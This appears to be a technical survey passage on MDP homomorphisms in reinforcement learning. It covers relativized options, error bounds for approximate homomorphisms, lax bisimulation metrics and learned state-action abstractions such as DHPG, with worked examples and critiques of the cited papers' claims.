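Ravindran and Barto's second test was a game with several robots and four rooms, each 20 by 20 cells with a diamond in it. Some robots wander at random and get in the way. Three of the rooms also contain a "delayer", which chases the agent and holds it for a random time after catching it. The game has about 2.5 × 10⁵⁶ states. The option MDP is a single room with one delayer, whose pursuit speed and grip don't match those of any robot in the game. The agent has to work out how the room is oriented and which robot is the delayer. With eight orientations and up to five robots, there are up to 40 candidate combinations.

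Because no room matches the image exactly, even the best candidate sometimes maps a real move to an impossible one. The candidate's probability would then drop to 0 and never recover. Ravindran and Barto therefore replace any transition probability below 0.01 with 0.01. A single contradiction still lowers the candidate's probability by a factor of 90 relative to a rival that gave the move a probability of 0.9, but later evidence can reverse the drop.

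On average over ten runs, the agent learned faster at first than an agent with four ordinary options but did worse in the end. In a typical run, the correct candidate in room 4 already had the largest weight after 600 updates, and its weight was close to 1 after about 1,000. Room 2 has no delayer, so no candidate was correct there and the weights kept shifting. The agent could still fetch the diamond there if it found the right orientation, although it was then treating a harmless robot as a pursuer.

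This success depended on letting the agent keep changing the option's policy, since a fixed policy did very poorly. Ravindran and Barto suggest, but did not test, two safeguards for states where the shared policy fails. The agent could learn those states separately with ordinary actions, or it could train a separate copy of the option for them from scratch.

Identifying the delayer amounts to placing a pointer on "the robot chasing me". Ravindran develops this into options with several pointers, each selecting one object's features. With eight robots, there are 56 ways to place two pointers on different robots. If the evidence for each pointer does not depend on the other, the agent can keep eight weights for each, or 16 in all. The update has to take both pointers into account if the right place for one depends on the other.

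### A subtask solved correctly can serve the whole task badly

Two rewards apply to a relativized option, the one in its option MDP and the one for the main task. The lifting theorem guarantees optimality only for the option MDP's reward.

Ravindran illustrates the difference by adding a penalty to the option MDP, but not to the main task, for the four squares in the middle of the room. The option's optimal policy then goes round these squares, although walking straight across them would be better for collecting all five objects. If the detour adds four steps in each room and actions never fail, the final reward arrives 20 steps later. With γ = 0.9, its discounted value is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of what it would have been.

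A policy is recursively optimal if each option is optimal for its own subtask, given that the options it calls are recursively optimal too. It is hierarchically optimal if no policy that fits the same hierarchy does better on the main task. The detour is recursively optimal, and the straight path is hierarchically optimal. Either kind of policy may be suboptimal for the original process, because the hierarchy may exclude every optimal policy.

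Ravindran chooses recursive optimality because it gives better policies for the subtasks, which the agent can reuse in other tasks. The learning method he uses converges to a recursively optimal policy with probability 1 if the learning rates meet standard conditions and each option tries every action infinitely often while gradually ceasing to explore. If the options kept exploring, the agent would go on learning the main task with options that still deliberately take suboptimal actions.

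The opposite conflict occurs if the main task penalizes the middle squares and the option MDP does not. The agent then walks straight through them while following the option. The policy for the main task can choose whether to start the option but not which path it takes. With a relativized option, the missing penalty affects every room where the option is used.

### Variational homomorphisms

*Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to options that the agent learns in continuous spaces. It avoids the semi-Markov process by having the agent choose an option at every step, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the previous option. The agent continues an option by choosing it again. The state therefore includes the previous option along with the current state, and the action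 includes the current option along with the original action.

Their homomorphism maps both kinds of pair and must preserve rewards and transitions, as before. It must also be consistent with a map on states alone, so that pairs with the same state map to pairs with the same abstract state. Li and colleagues build on Panangaden and colleagues' work on continuous processes to prove that optimal values agree and that every policy of the image has a lift with the same value.

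Their algorithm, the Variational Markovian Option Critic (VMOC), maximizes reward plus the entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of their randomness, to encourage exploration and keep the options different from one another. Li and colleagues show that the objective for a lifted policy equals the objective for the image policy plus the entropy of the choice among original actions with the same image. They conclude that the image's objective is a lower bound on the original's, and that improving a policy in the image guarantees an improvement in the original.

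The second conclusion does not follow, because the extra entropy can fall by more than the bound rises. Suppose an agent makes one choice among three actions. Two earn 0 and map to the same abstract action, and the third earns 0.5 and maps to another. If reward and entropy have equal weight, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. The third action therefore has a probability of 45 per cent in the original and 62 per cent in the image, where there is only one other action. Raising the probability from 45 to 62 per cent improves the policy in the image but makes its evenly split lift worse in the original. The entropy bonus depends on how many original actions map to the same abstract action, and the image does not record this number. The discrepancy almost vanishes in this example if entropy has a weight of 0.05, the value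 Li and colleagues use for their locomotion tests. Their proof of the lower bound also has a gap, because it assumes that entropy is never negative, which is true for finitely many actions but not for continuous ones.

The first set of experiments used ten simulated control tasks, most of which involved moving a body, with four options and ten runs per task. Li and colleagues report that VMOC beat six other option-learning algorithms and PPO, a standard algorithm without options, on every task except balancing a double pendulum. They did not compare it with soft actor-critic, the algorithm without options that VMOC extends, so VMOC's advantage could come from the options, from soft actor-critic's way of reusing old data, or from both.

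In the second set, options represented reasoning steps in a language model with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained the model to compress written reasoning into sequences of tokens from a vocabulary of six options, and then to answer from these sequences. They used only supervised training, without the reinforcement learning that is meant to follow it. The table compares the scores with those of the same model when trained on written reasoning and when trained on answers alone.

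| Test | VMOC training | Written reasoning | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug (mathematics) | 37.5 | 60.8 | 28.7 |
| GSM8k-Aug-NL (the same, reasoning in words) | 43.8 | 55.1 | 28.7 |
| CommonSense (logic) | 78.1 | 68.2 | 74.9 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 31.3 | 66.7 | 44.1 |
| GSM-HARD (larger numbers) | 15.6 | 15.8 | 6.8 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 62.5 | 99.3 | 69.2 |

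VMOC training scored highest of the methods tested on CommonSense. On GSM-HARD, training on written reasoning scored slightly higher than VMOC training in Li and colleagues' own figures, although they claim the best result for VMOC. On SVAMP and MultiArith, VMOC training did worse than training on answers alone.

Li and colleagues ran both sets of experiments without constructing an image and checking that it preserves rewards and transitions. The scores measure how well the learned options work and do not test the theorems about homomorphisms.

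## Approximate homomorphisms and what their error bounds guarantee

Ravindran's relativized option used an average of the slip probabilities in five rooms. The same method works for any map that merges state-action pairs, with each merged pair given an average of the original pairs' rewards and transition probabilities. Exact homomorphisms are too fragile for most practical purposes. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, 2008) points out that a small change in one reward or probability can make two matching pairs differ, so exact matches are unlikely in a model estimated from data.

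An approximate homomorphism has a state map f and action maps g_s, as before, but its image satisfies

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ w(q, b) R(q, b)

P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(t)) = Σ w(q, b) T(q, b, [t])

Both sums run over the pairs (q, b) in the block of (s, a), and the weights w in each block add up to 1. In his thesis, Ravindran gives every pair in a block the same weight. In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto allow any weights and recommend weighting each pair by how often the agent meets it. An agent that learns from experience in the image applies those weights automatically.

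They give the example of a board where a step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and a step north with probability 0.8, and the agent stays put if a step fails. Suppose this is the five-by-five mirrored board and steps south and west always succeed. Folding the board merges east at A with north at B, and the merged action succeeds with probability 0.85.

Two numbers measure how far the image is from the original. K_r is the largest difference between the reward of a state-action pair and the reward of its image. On the board it is 0.05, because a step into the goal earns 0.9 on average going east, 0.8 going north and 0.85 in the image. To find K_p, we take each pair, add up the absolute differences between its block transition probabilities and those of its image, and keep the largest total. On the board it is 0.1, because the probabilities of moving and staying are each off by 0.05.

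### The bound and its factors

Ravindran derives a bound on the loss from results that Whitt published in 1978 for a more general class of decision problems. If π is the lift of an optimal policy for the image, then in every state s

V∗(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [ K_r + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × K_p/2 ]

where δ is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards in the image.

The expression in brackets limits the error from looking one step ahead. Suppose we evaluate a state-action pair once with the original's reward and transitions and once with the image's, using the image's optimal values for the next state both times. The rewards differ by at most K_r. K_p counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess, so at most K_p/2 of the probability goes to the wrong block. Landing in the wrong block changes the next state's value by at most the difference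 between the best and worst values in the image, which cannot exceed δ/(1 − γ). We multiply this by γ because the next state is one step away.

The same error can recur at every step, which multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ). The result bounds how far the image's values can be from both the true optimal values and the lifted policy's values. Adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

If K_r = 0.05, K_p = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1 in both processes, the brackets contain 0.05 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the bound is 20 × 0.5 = 10. But every discounted sum of such rewards is between 0 and 10, so the bound guarantees nothing, because no policy could lose more than 10.

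| γ | Bound | Range of possible values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 100 |

At γ = 0.9, nine tenths of the bound comes from the transition error. The bound is proportional to the errors, so making them fifty times smaller would reduce it from 10 to a useful 0.2.

Without discounting there is no bound, because 1/(1 − γ) is infinite at γ = 1, and Ravindran notes that the loss itself can then be unlimited. For example, a process might have one state and two actions, one earning 0.1 at every step and the other nothing. Merging the actions gives an image that earns 0.05 per step, with K_r = 0.05 and K_p = 0. If the lifted policy always takes the worse action, it loses 0.1/(1 − γ), which equals the bound. The bound therefore cannot be lowered for all processes at once, and the loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

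The bound doesn't apply to semi-Markov processes either. Ravindran explains that errors accumulate over actions that last several steps, and he expects similar but looser bounds for these processes.

### When the actual loss is smaller

The image rewards of the folded board range from 0 to 0.85, so its bound is 8.65, but the actual loss is zero. To reach the goal, the agent needs a certain number of successful steps east and north, and their order doesn't affect how long they take. Every policy that always moves towards the goal is therefore optimal, including the lifted policy. The image's values for A and B are wrong, however. Both are 0.769 in the image, while the true values are 0.784 for A and 0.752 for B.

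Ravindran explains that a policy that picks the best action depends only on which action ranks first, so an image with wrong values can still produce an optimal policy. We can sometimes verify this from the image. Every Q∗ in the image is within half the bound of the true one. If no actions merge and the best action's Q∗ in each image state exceeds the next best by more than the bound, the errors cannot change which action is best. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the board does not meet it.

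Solving the image also lets us tighten the bound by replacing δ/(1 − γ) with the actual range of the image's values. On the board, this range is 0.98, and the bound falls to 1.9. This bound still guarantees nothing, because only the step into the goal earns a reward and no policy can earn more than 1.

The bound is also far above the actual loss for the earlier preference in the four-state process, a bonus of 0.3 in s₂ and a penalty of 0.3 in s₃. Merged pairs differ from their average by 0.3 in reward and not at all in block transition probabilities, so K_r = 0.3, K_p = 0, and the bound is 6. The lifted policy with an even split loses only about 0.19 from s₁, and even the worst policy in the process loses about 1.0. The bound is loose because it allows for an error of 0.3 at every step forever, while an agent in this process soon reaches s₄, where the error is zero.

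Ravindran points out that the bound depends on how we average. Suppose the agent always takes a₁ in s₁ and so visits s₂ four times as often as s₃. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the better action in σ₂ has a reward of 0.98, and the image's value for s₁ is 1.053, which is correct for this agent. But K_r rises to 0.48, because (s₃, a₂) has a reward of only 0.5, and the bound rises to 9.6. Weights that make the image more accurate for one policy can therefore loosen the bound. If the weights match how often the agent visits each state, we also have to recompute the bound when its behaviour changes.

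### Best and worst cases

An image can store the range of rewards and probabilities in each block instead of their averages. Ravindran calls the resulting map a bounded approximate homomorphism. Its image is a bounded-parameter MDP, in which every reward and transition probability is an interval. Givan, Leach and Dean introduced this model in 2000.

Solving such a model gives an upper and a lower limit on the optimal value of each state. Interval value iteration gives the upper limit by using the most favourable numbers in the intervals at every step, and a second calculation with the least favourable numbers gives the lower limit.

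Ravindran illustrates this with a room whose four quarters are almost mirror images. Some squares are open in one quarter and blocked in another, so the probability of entering the merged square is somewhere between 0 and 1. The optimistic calculation treats all such squares as open, and the pessimistic one treats them as walls. If those walls block every route to the goal, the reduction is not worth using.

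His printed formula computes each interval over the states in a block for a fixed action name, which does not suit a map that renames actions. In the four-state process, it would combine a₁ in s₂ with a₁ in s₃ and give an interval from 0.2 to 0.8, although the homomorphism is exact. The interval should cover the state-action pairs that the map merges.

With this correction, we can apply intervals to the preference for s₂ over s₃. In σ₂, the reward for α₂ is between 0.5 and 1.1, and the reward for α₁ is between −0.1 and 0.5. The value of s₁ is then between 0.54 and 1.28, which includes the true optimum of 1.05. α₁ is best in the optimistic case and α₂ in the pessimistic one, so the intervals don't determine the policy. But an agent that takes α₂ earns at least 0.54 from s₁, so it loses at most 0.74, a much tighter bound than 6.

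Ravindran and Barto consider interval bounds very loose, because most of the processes that fit the intervals correspond to nothing in the original. In this example, though, the intervals do better because they account for how soon the agent reaches s₄. Choosing the blocks remains a problem. Ravindran reports that Givan and colleagues found no unique best interval model for a process, and no rule of thumb that always finds a best one.

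### Distances between states

The bounds so far apply to a given partition. A bisimulation metric, used earlier to find similar states for transfer, can also help choose the partition. Ferns and colleagues introduced it in 2004, and Taylor and colleagues adapted it to actions with different names.

They first define the distance between two state-action pairs:

d((s, a), (u, b)) = c_r |R(s, a) − R(u, b)| + c_p W(P(s, a, ·), P(u, b, ·))

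W is the Kantorovich distance between two probability distributions. To turn one distribution into the other, we move probability between states and multiply each amount moved by the distance between the two states. W is the smallest possible sum of these products. Since W depends on the distances between states, we start with all distances at zero and update them repeatedly until they converge. The constants c_r and c_p add up to at most 1, and c_p must be at least γ. With γ = 0.9, we can use c_r = 0.1 and c_p = 0.9.

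The ordinary bisimulation metric compares each action in state s with the same action in state u and takes the largest distance over all actions. The lax bisimulation metric instead matches each action in s with the closest action in u, and each action in u with the closest in s. The distance between the states is the largest distance between matched actions.

In the four-state process with its original reward, the ordinary distance between s₂ and s₃ is about 0.106, while the lax distance is 0, because a₁ in one matches a₂ in the other. Taylor and colleagues prove that the lax distance is 0 exactly when some homomorphism merges the two states, and that

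c_r |V∗(s) − V∗(u)| ≤ lax distance ≤ ordinary distance

For s₂ and s₃, the ordinary metric allows the optimal values to differ by up to 1.06, while the lax metric shows that they are equal.

To build an image, we choose a representative state for each block and match the other states' actions to its actions. If every state is within ε of its representative, the image's optimal values are within 2ε/(c_r(1 − γ)) of the true ones. Any image policy's value is also within this bound of its lift's value, so lifting the image's optimal policy gives a loss of at most twice the bound. With γ = 0.9 and c_r = 0.1, the maximum loss is 400ε, so guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires ε below 0.0025.

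Taylor and colleagues also tighten the bound that Ravindran took from Whitt. That bound treats all misplaced transition probability as if it had moved from the best image state to the worst. Taylor and colleagues replace K_p with a Kantorovich distance, so a shift in probability between similar blocks adds little to the bound.

Taylor and colleagues tested the metrics on a cross with four arms of six cells each and a reward in the centre, where moves succeed with probability 0.8. The natural reduction merges the four cells at each distance from the centre, leaving seven blocks. As they raised the tolerance, the lax metric quickly reduced the 25 states to about six or seven blocks. The ordinary metric first merged neighbouring cells, which can behave quite differently. They acknowledge that the lax metric can require a lot of computation, because every action in one state must be compared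 with every action in the other, and each comparison involves solving an optimization problem.

Another metric, which *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) attributes to Castro (2020), compares two states only under a fixed policy. Under the optimal lifted policy, s₂ and s₃ are at distance 0, whatever the actions are called. But this distance doesn't reflect actions that the policy never takes. The definitions of the ordinary, lax and fixed-policy metrics all require γ < 1.

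Distances alone do not determine a partition. If x is within ε of y and y is within ε of z, x and z may be as much as 2ε apart. In that case, we can merge y with x or with z, but not both, if every two states in a block must be within ε of each other. Lee and colleagues face this choice when they merge delayed histories, since they require any two histories in a block to have beliefs within a tolerance of each other. Exact equivalence avoids this problem because it is transitive.

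*A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) bounds the loss at 2ε/(1 − γ) when all states in each block are within ε of one another. It also claims that every other partition with this guarantee merges at least as much, so its own partition discards the least information. This can be true only if the definition of a valid partition excludes the partition that merges no states, which has no loss and discards no information.

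### Abstractions that can express a good policy

A small model may keep a good policy even if it predicts badly. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) studies blocks of states combined with options that start anywhere in a block and stop on leaving it. The paper defines the loss as the shortfall of the best policy these options can express, which an agent may not find. Ravindran's bound instead applies to the policy we get by solving the image.

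They give four sufficient conditions for a small loss. The first three require each block to have at least one option close to the optimal one. In the table, N is the number of states and R_max is an upper limit on the reward.

| What must be close | Bound on the loss | With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The option's value, within ε_Q | ε_Q/(1 − γ) | 10ε_Q |
| Its rewards and discounted outcomes, within ε_R and ε_T | (ε_R + N ε_T R_max)/(1 − γ)² | 100ε_R + 100N ε_T |
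| Its probability of stopping in each state after each number of steps, within τ (only for tasks of reaching a goal) | γτN/(1 − γ)² | 90τN |
| The image's rewards and transitions, within ε_r and ε_p | 2/(1 − γ) × [ε_r + γR_max/(1 − γ) × ε_p/2] | 20ε_r + 90ε_p |

The last row is Ravindran's formula with R_max in place of δ. As printed, the formula's error terms compare the chosen option with every action, including those the option does not take. Under that definition, even the exact four-state homomorphism would have a reward error of 0.6, so the comparison should cover only the actions the option takes.

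Abel and colleagues also prove that if the loss is at most η, every state must have an available option whose value is within η of the optimal option's. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a block contains two states, and its only options are "always left", which is best in one, and "always right", which is best in the other. Each state has an optimal option, but a policy for the blocks has to choose the same option for both.

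An experiment tested the value condition on a grid of four rooms, with each room as a block and options computed from a solution to the task. With one good option per room, a standard learning algorithm found a near-optimal policy even from a small sample. Adding more options lowered its performance for the same amount of data, although the best policy was still available. With random options, it failed even at the largest sample size, one million.

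Guarantees based on value do not require the reduced process to be Markov. Earlier, the states p and q both had value 0.9, but the reward came immediately from p and one step later from q. If we merge them, the next reward depends on which of the two the agent is in, so the merged state doesn't determine what happens next. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) shows that some reductions of this kind, called Q-uniform homomorphisms, still have a bounded loss. The original process doesn't have to be Markov either.

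### Errors inside a larger system

Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the difference between what the image predicts for a policy and what its lift earns. The bound applies to any policy, optimal or not, but the map must leave actions unchanged. If ε_r and ε_P are the reward and transition errors, measured like K_r and K_p, the difference is at most

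(ε_r + γ V_max ε_P)/(1 − γ), where V_max = R_max/(1 − γ)

With errors of 0.05 and 0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards from 0 to 1, Zhang's bound is 9.5. The reasoning behind Ravindran's bound gives 5 for the same difference. Zhang uses the largest possible value, 10, but half the range of values is enough, because subtracting 5 from every value puts them all between −5 and 5 without changing any difference between expected values.

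Zhang's newer result concerns a component inside a larger system. Suppose each decision has two stages, both with γ = 0.9, and an approximate model of one stage is off by at most 0.05 in a single evaluation. A full cycle discounts the future by a factor of 0.81, so an error in the first stage changes the value of the whole system by at most 0.05/(1 − 0.81) = 0.05/0.19 ≈ 0.26. An error in the second stage counts one step later, so the limit is 0.9 × 0.05/0.19 ≈ 0.24.

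The theorem assumes the system uses the approximate component only once, so it doesn't directly cover a relativized option shared by five rooms, where the same error enters in five places. Zhang notes that systems that copy a component need a separate analysis.

### Errors are measured against a stated reward

If the designer of the four-state model leaves the preference for s₂ over s₃ out of the reward, then K_r, K_p, the bound on the loss, and the lax distance between s₂ and s₃ are all zero. The lifted policy with an even split still loses 0.19 under the full goal. The theorems still hold, because they bound only the loss in the reward that the designer supplied.

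Removing the reward from the metric does not solve this. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a metric by Rudolph and colleagues (2024) that replaces differences in reward with differences relevant to control. Such a metric may ignore the randomly coloured lamp in the corridor because the agent can't affect its colour, even though someone's goal could depend on that colour.

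A designer who knows that the reward she left out never exceeds ω in absolute value can include it in the bound. The missing reward adds at most ω to K_r, and so at most 2ω/(1 − γ) to the bound, which is 20ω at γ = 0.9. For the preference of size 0.3, this gives the earlier figure of 6. But she has to get ω from another source, because neither the image nor its measured errors contain any information about it.

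## Learning the map from experience

The error bounds in the previous section apply to a given map. An agent that sees through a camera cannot list its states or look up their transition probabilities, so it has to learn the map from recorded steps. Researchers turn the two conditions on a homomorphism into losses, which measure how badly the conditions fail, and train several neural networks to reduce these losses.

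### From two conditions to two losses

A state encoder f turns each state s into a list of numbers f(s), the abstract state. An action encoder g turns an action, given the state, into an abstract action g_s(a). One predictor, T̄, estimates the next abstract state, and another, R̄, estimates the reward. For a recorded step in which action a led from s to s′ and earned r, the losses are

transition loss = ‖f(s′) − T̄(f(s), g_s(a))‖²

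reward loss = (r − R̄(f(s), g_s(a)))²

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If transitions are deterministic and both losses are zero for every possible step, the two encoders form a homomorphism.

Random transitions make the map harder to learn. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin, and an encoder places heads at +1 and tails at −1. The best single prediction is 0, so the squared-error transition loss is 1 on every toss, even though the map that keeps heads and tails apart is an exact homomorphism. An encoder that merges them has a loss of 0. Minimising squared error therefore favours erasing unpredictable differences, whether or not they matter.

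### The solution with one point

An encoder that sends every state to the same point has zero transition loss, because T̄ always predicts the next abstract state correctly. Training can also approach this solution gradually. If we divide all abstract states by 10 and adjust the predictor to match, the transition loss falls by a factor of 100, but the prediction errors are just as large relative to the distances between abstract states.

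The reward loss rules out a complete collapse unless the reward is constant, the case treated earlier, because the encoder has to separate states with different rewards. The transition loss then separates states that lead to those states from states that don't, much as the refinement algorithm splits blocks. But the penalty for collapse is small when rewards are rare. If one step in a hundred earns 1 and the rest earn 0, a collapsed encoder can predict 0.01 every time, for an average reward loss of about 0.01.

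A contrastive loss penalizes collapse directly. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) compares each predicted next state with J other states from the same recorded run. Each comparison adds max(0, 1 − d) to the loss, where d is half the squared distance between the prediction and the other state's encoding. With a collapsed encoder, every comparison adds the full penalty of 1. The penalty falls to zero once the two points are at least √2 apart.

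"Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms" proves that, in a deterministic process, the learned map is a homomorphism if the whole loss converges to zero and the training data cover every state-action pair. In practice the loss won't quite reach zero, because random sampling sometimes picks the true next state as a negative example.

The theorem also implies a limit on merging states. The contrastive part is zero only if the map separates every state that a step can lead to from every state sampled against it. If the sampling covers all pairs of states, the map can still merge actions, but it cannot merge states that the agent can enter. On the mirrored board, it would have to separate A and B, which the fold merges. The contrastive loss thus prevents collapse but also discourages legitimate mergers. The resulting image is larger but can express more goals.

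### Planning in a learned image

The 2020 method separates learning the map from choosing what to do:

1. Collect 1,000 runs of a policy that acts at random.
2. Train the encoders and predictors on them. An abstract action is a displacement, so T̄ simply adds it to the current abstract state.
3. Encode 1,024 recorded states and remove duplicates. The remaining points are the states of the image.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities. The closer a point is to the predicted next state, the higher its probability.
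5. Encode a picture of the goal, and give a reward of 1 at that point and 0 elsewhere.
6. Solve the image by value iteration. To act, encode the present observation and take the action with the highest Q at the nearest points.

In the first test, the agent had to fetch a key in a room and carry it to one of the four corners. The table shows the average number of steps the agent needed on test goals. Lower is better, and each episode lasted at most 100 steps.

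| Comparison states per step (J) | With the reward loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 68.5 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

Without comparison states, the agent usually failed even with the reward loss. van der Pol and colleagues suggest that the rewards were too sparse to keep the states apart, and their plots show the abstract states bunched together. With one comparison state, the map needed the reward loss as well. With three or more, it no longer needed rewards and formed two copies of the room's grid, one for before the agent picks up the key and one for after.

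Another test used CartPole, a pole-balancing task where longer episodes are better. The agent balanced the pole for 186 steps with five comparison states and 39 with none, while a standard learner that does not build a model reached 198. When each method had only 100 recorded runs, the agent reached 172 steps with five comparison states and 73 with none, and the standard learner reached 24.

In the third test, the agent had to shift a picture of a garment to a given position on a seven-by-seven grid. For one garment, the learned abstract states formed a square grid, but the grids of different garments did not line up. A smaller abstract process would use the same 49 states for every garment. Neither loss increases when equivalent states stay apart, so training did not merge them. Van der Pol and colleagues leave this kind of clustering to later work.

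All three tests used deterministic processes, and random behaviour was enough to collect useful data in each. An agent that has to explore to find its first reward would learn its map from the places it happened to visit.

### A policy gradient through the image

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues learn the map together with the policy, instead of finishing it before planning. Their method is for continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the Q-values of the actor's policy. Training adjusts each weight θ of the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

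Their main theorem shows that an exact image gives the same adjustment as the original process. With a single action variable, for the policy π and its counterpart π̄ in the image,

∂Q/∂a × ∂π/∂θ = ∂Q̄/∂ā × ∂π̄/∂θ

A pendulum shows why. Mirroring it reverses the signs of its angle, velocity and torque a, so we can fold the left half of its states onto the right half by setting the abstract action ā to −a in the left half. There, a change that increases the torque decreases the abstract action. Both factors on the right side of the equation therefore have the opposite sign from those on the left side, so the products agree. The general proof cancels a matrix against its inverse in the same way, so it needs one-to-one action maps, as their lifting result did.

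The algorithm, Deep Homomorphic Policy Gradient (DHPG), repeats four operations on batches of stored steps:

1. Reduce the transition and reward losses.
2. Shuffle the batch to form pairs of steps, and fit the distance between the abstract states of each pair to a target. The target is the difference in reward plus a multiple of the distance between the predicted next states.
3. Train two critics, one on the original states and actions and one on the abstract ones.
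4. At every second round, adjust the actor to raise the sum of the two critics' estimates.

The second operation adapts the lax bisimulation metric, but it compares states, while the metric's formula compares state-action pairs. On the mirrored board, a batch might contain both a step east and a step north from A. The distance between A and itself is zero, but the two steps lead to different abstract cells, so the target is positive and even an exact homomorphism would have a positive loss. The conflict is smaller if the stored steps come from a policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given state, but then the loss measures similarity only under that policy.

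Two other simplifications affect which processes the method suits. The reward predictor takes the abstract state as input but not the abstract action, so in the four-state process it could not predict different rewards for the two actions in σ₂, whose rewards are 0.8 and 0.2. The transition predictor outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but the loss as printed is the squared distance between the true next state and a random draw from that distribution. This loss is smallest when the distribution has no spread, however random the transitions are, which matters little for simulated bodies that move almost deterministically.

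#### What the experiments found

The main experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, which contains simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole or making a body walk. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues trained agents on camera images in 16 tasks, with ten runs each, and combined the results of 14. They left out the other two because no algorithm learned them within a million steps. They had also excluded domains that need a lot of exploration, where collapse would be most likely.

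In the reported experiments, DHPG matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with, including DrQ-v2, a leading method at the time that trains on randomly shifted images. DHPG had 2.62 million weights to DrQ-v2's 2.23 million, but enlarging DrQ-v2 to 2.65 million did not change the result, so network size does not explain it.

Other tests examined the map. On the pendulum, it gave mirrored state-action pairs matching abstract actions. On CartPole, when the abstract state was limited to four numbers, as many as the real state has, only DHPG learned the task. In plots for a four-legged walker, diagonally opposite legs share abstract states. A homomorphism should find this sort of merger, but it would be a problem for someone who wanted the walker to spare one damaged leg. The plots are projections of longer lists of numbers, though, so points that coincide in them may still differ.

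Training the actor with the abstract critic alone worked well on simple tasks such as CartPole and the pendulum, but harder ones such as the walker also needed the original critic. The two critics' estimates grew closer during training, and Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues take this as a sign of a good map. But both critics learn from the same reward, so their agreement cannot show whether the map has merged different goals.

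#### Merging actions as well

Panangaden and colleagues extended the method to stochastic policies and many-to-one action maps. They gave the original and abstract policies separate networks and added a loss to keep the two policies consistent. This loss compares the mean and standard deviation of the original policy's encoded actions with those of the abstract policy's actions.

An exact lift requires the whole distributions to match. A policy that chooses +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and standard deviation as a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the two could earn very different rewards. The loss is therefore a practical approximation to the lift that the theory guarantees.

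The tests of the extension used tasks with continuous symmetries. In one, a car has to climb out of a valley whose cross-section is the same along its whole length, so the car's position along the valley doesn't matter, and neither do actions that change only that position. In others, the agent turns a cylinder or an ellipsoid to a target orientation. The random-policy version did better than the deterministic one on these tasks, as the theory would suggest, because it can merge the redundant actions. This merger drops the car's position along the valley, which would be needed if the car had to leave at a particular point.

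Panangaden and colleagues describe DHPG's gains over DrQ-v2 on the standard tasks as slight overall and highly dependent on the task. DHPG did better on tasks with clear symmetries, such as the pendulum, and equally well or slightly worse on complex tasks such as fast running.

The strongest rival in these results dates from 2021, so they don't show how DHPG compares with the image-based agents of 2025 and 2026. The underlying idea is still in use. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) calls homomorphisms a standard way to abstract states and actions together. One version of Lee and colleagues' method for delayed observations also learns its map.

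### Collapse before the first reward

The clearest study of collapse is *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021), which examines a related algorithm from 2020, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). DBC trains a state encoder so that distances between abstract states match a bisimulation metric under the agent's current policy. The paper shows that this can fail when rewards are sparse.

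With deterministic transitions, the distance between states i and j under a policy is

d(i, j) = c_r |rᵢ − rⱼ| + c_p d(i′, j′)

where i′ and j′ are the states that follow. Suppose we draw i and j independently from the states that the policy visits in the long run. The next states i′ and j′ then have the same distribution as i and j, so the average distance D appears on both sides of the averaged equation. If the average reward difference is Δ, then D = c_r Δ + c_p D, and so

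D = c_r Δ / (1 − c_p)

If every visited state earns the same reward, the average distance is zero, regardless of the transitions. If one visited state in a hundred earns 1 and the rest earn 0, Δ is about 0.02. With c_r = 1 and c_p = 0.9, the average distance is then about 0.2, while the largest possible distance is 10.

An agent can therefore merge states because of what it has done so far. In the three-cell corridor, suppose that only the left-hand cell gives a reward and that the agent's policy is always to go right. It never earns anything from the middle or right-hand cell, so the distance between them is zero. The ordinary bisimulation metric separates them because it also considers the action "left". If the encoder merges the two cells, the agent may find it harder to learn to go left, the policy under which they differ.

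The opposite failure is for distances to grow without limit. If the transition predictor places next states 1.2 times as far apart as the current ones and c_p = 0.9, each update multiplies distances by about 1.08.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong propose three remedies. To prevent explosions, they limit the length of the abstract states, since no true distance can exceed c_r/(1 − c_p) times the range of rewards. To prevent collapse, they give the agent an additional reward for reaching states that it predicts badly. They also train the encoder on inverse dynamics, which means predicting the agent's action from the abstract states before and after it.

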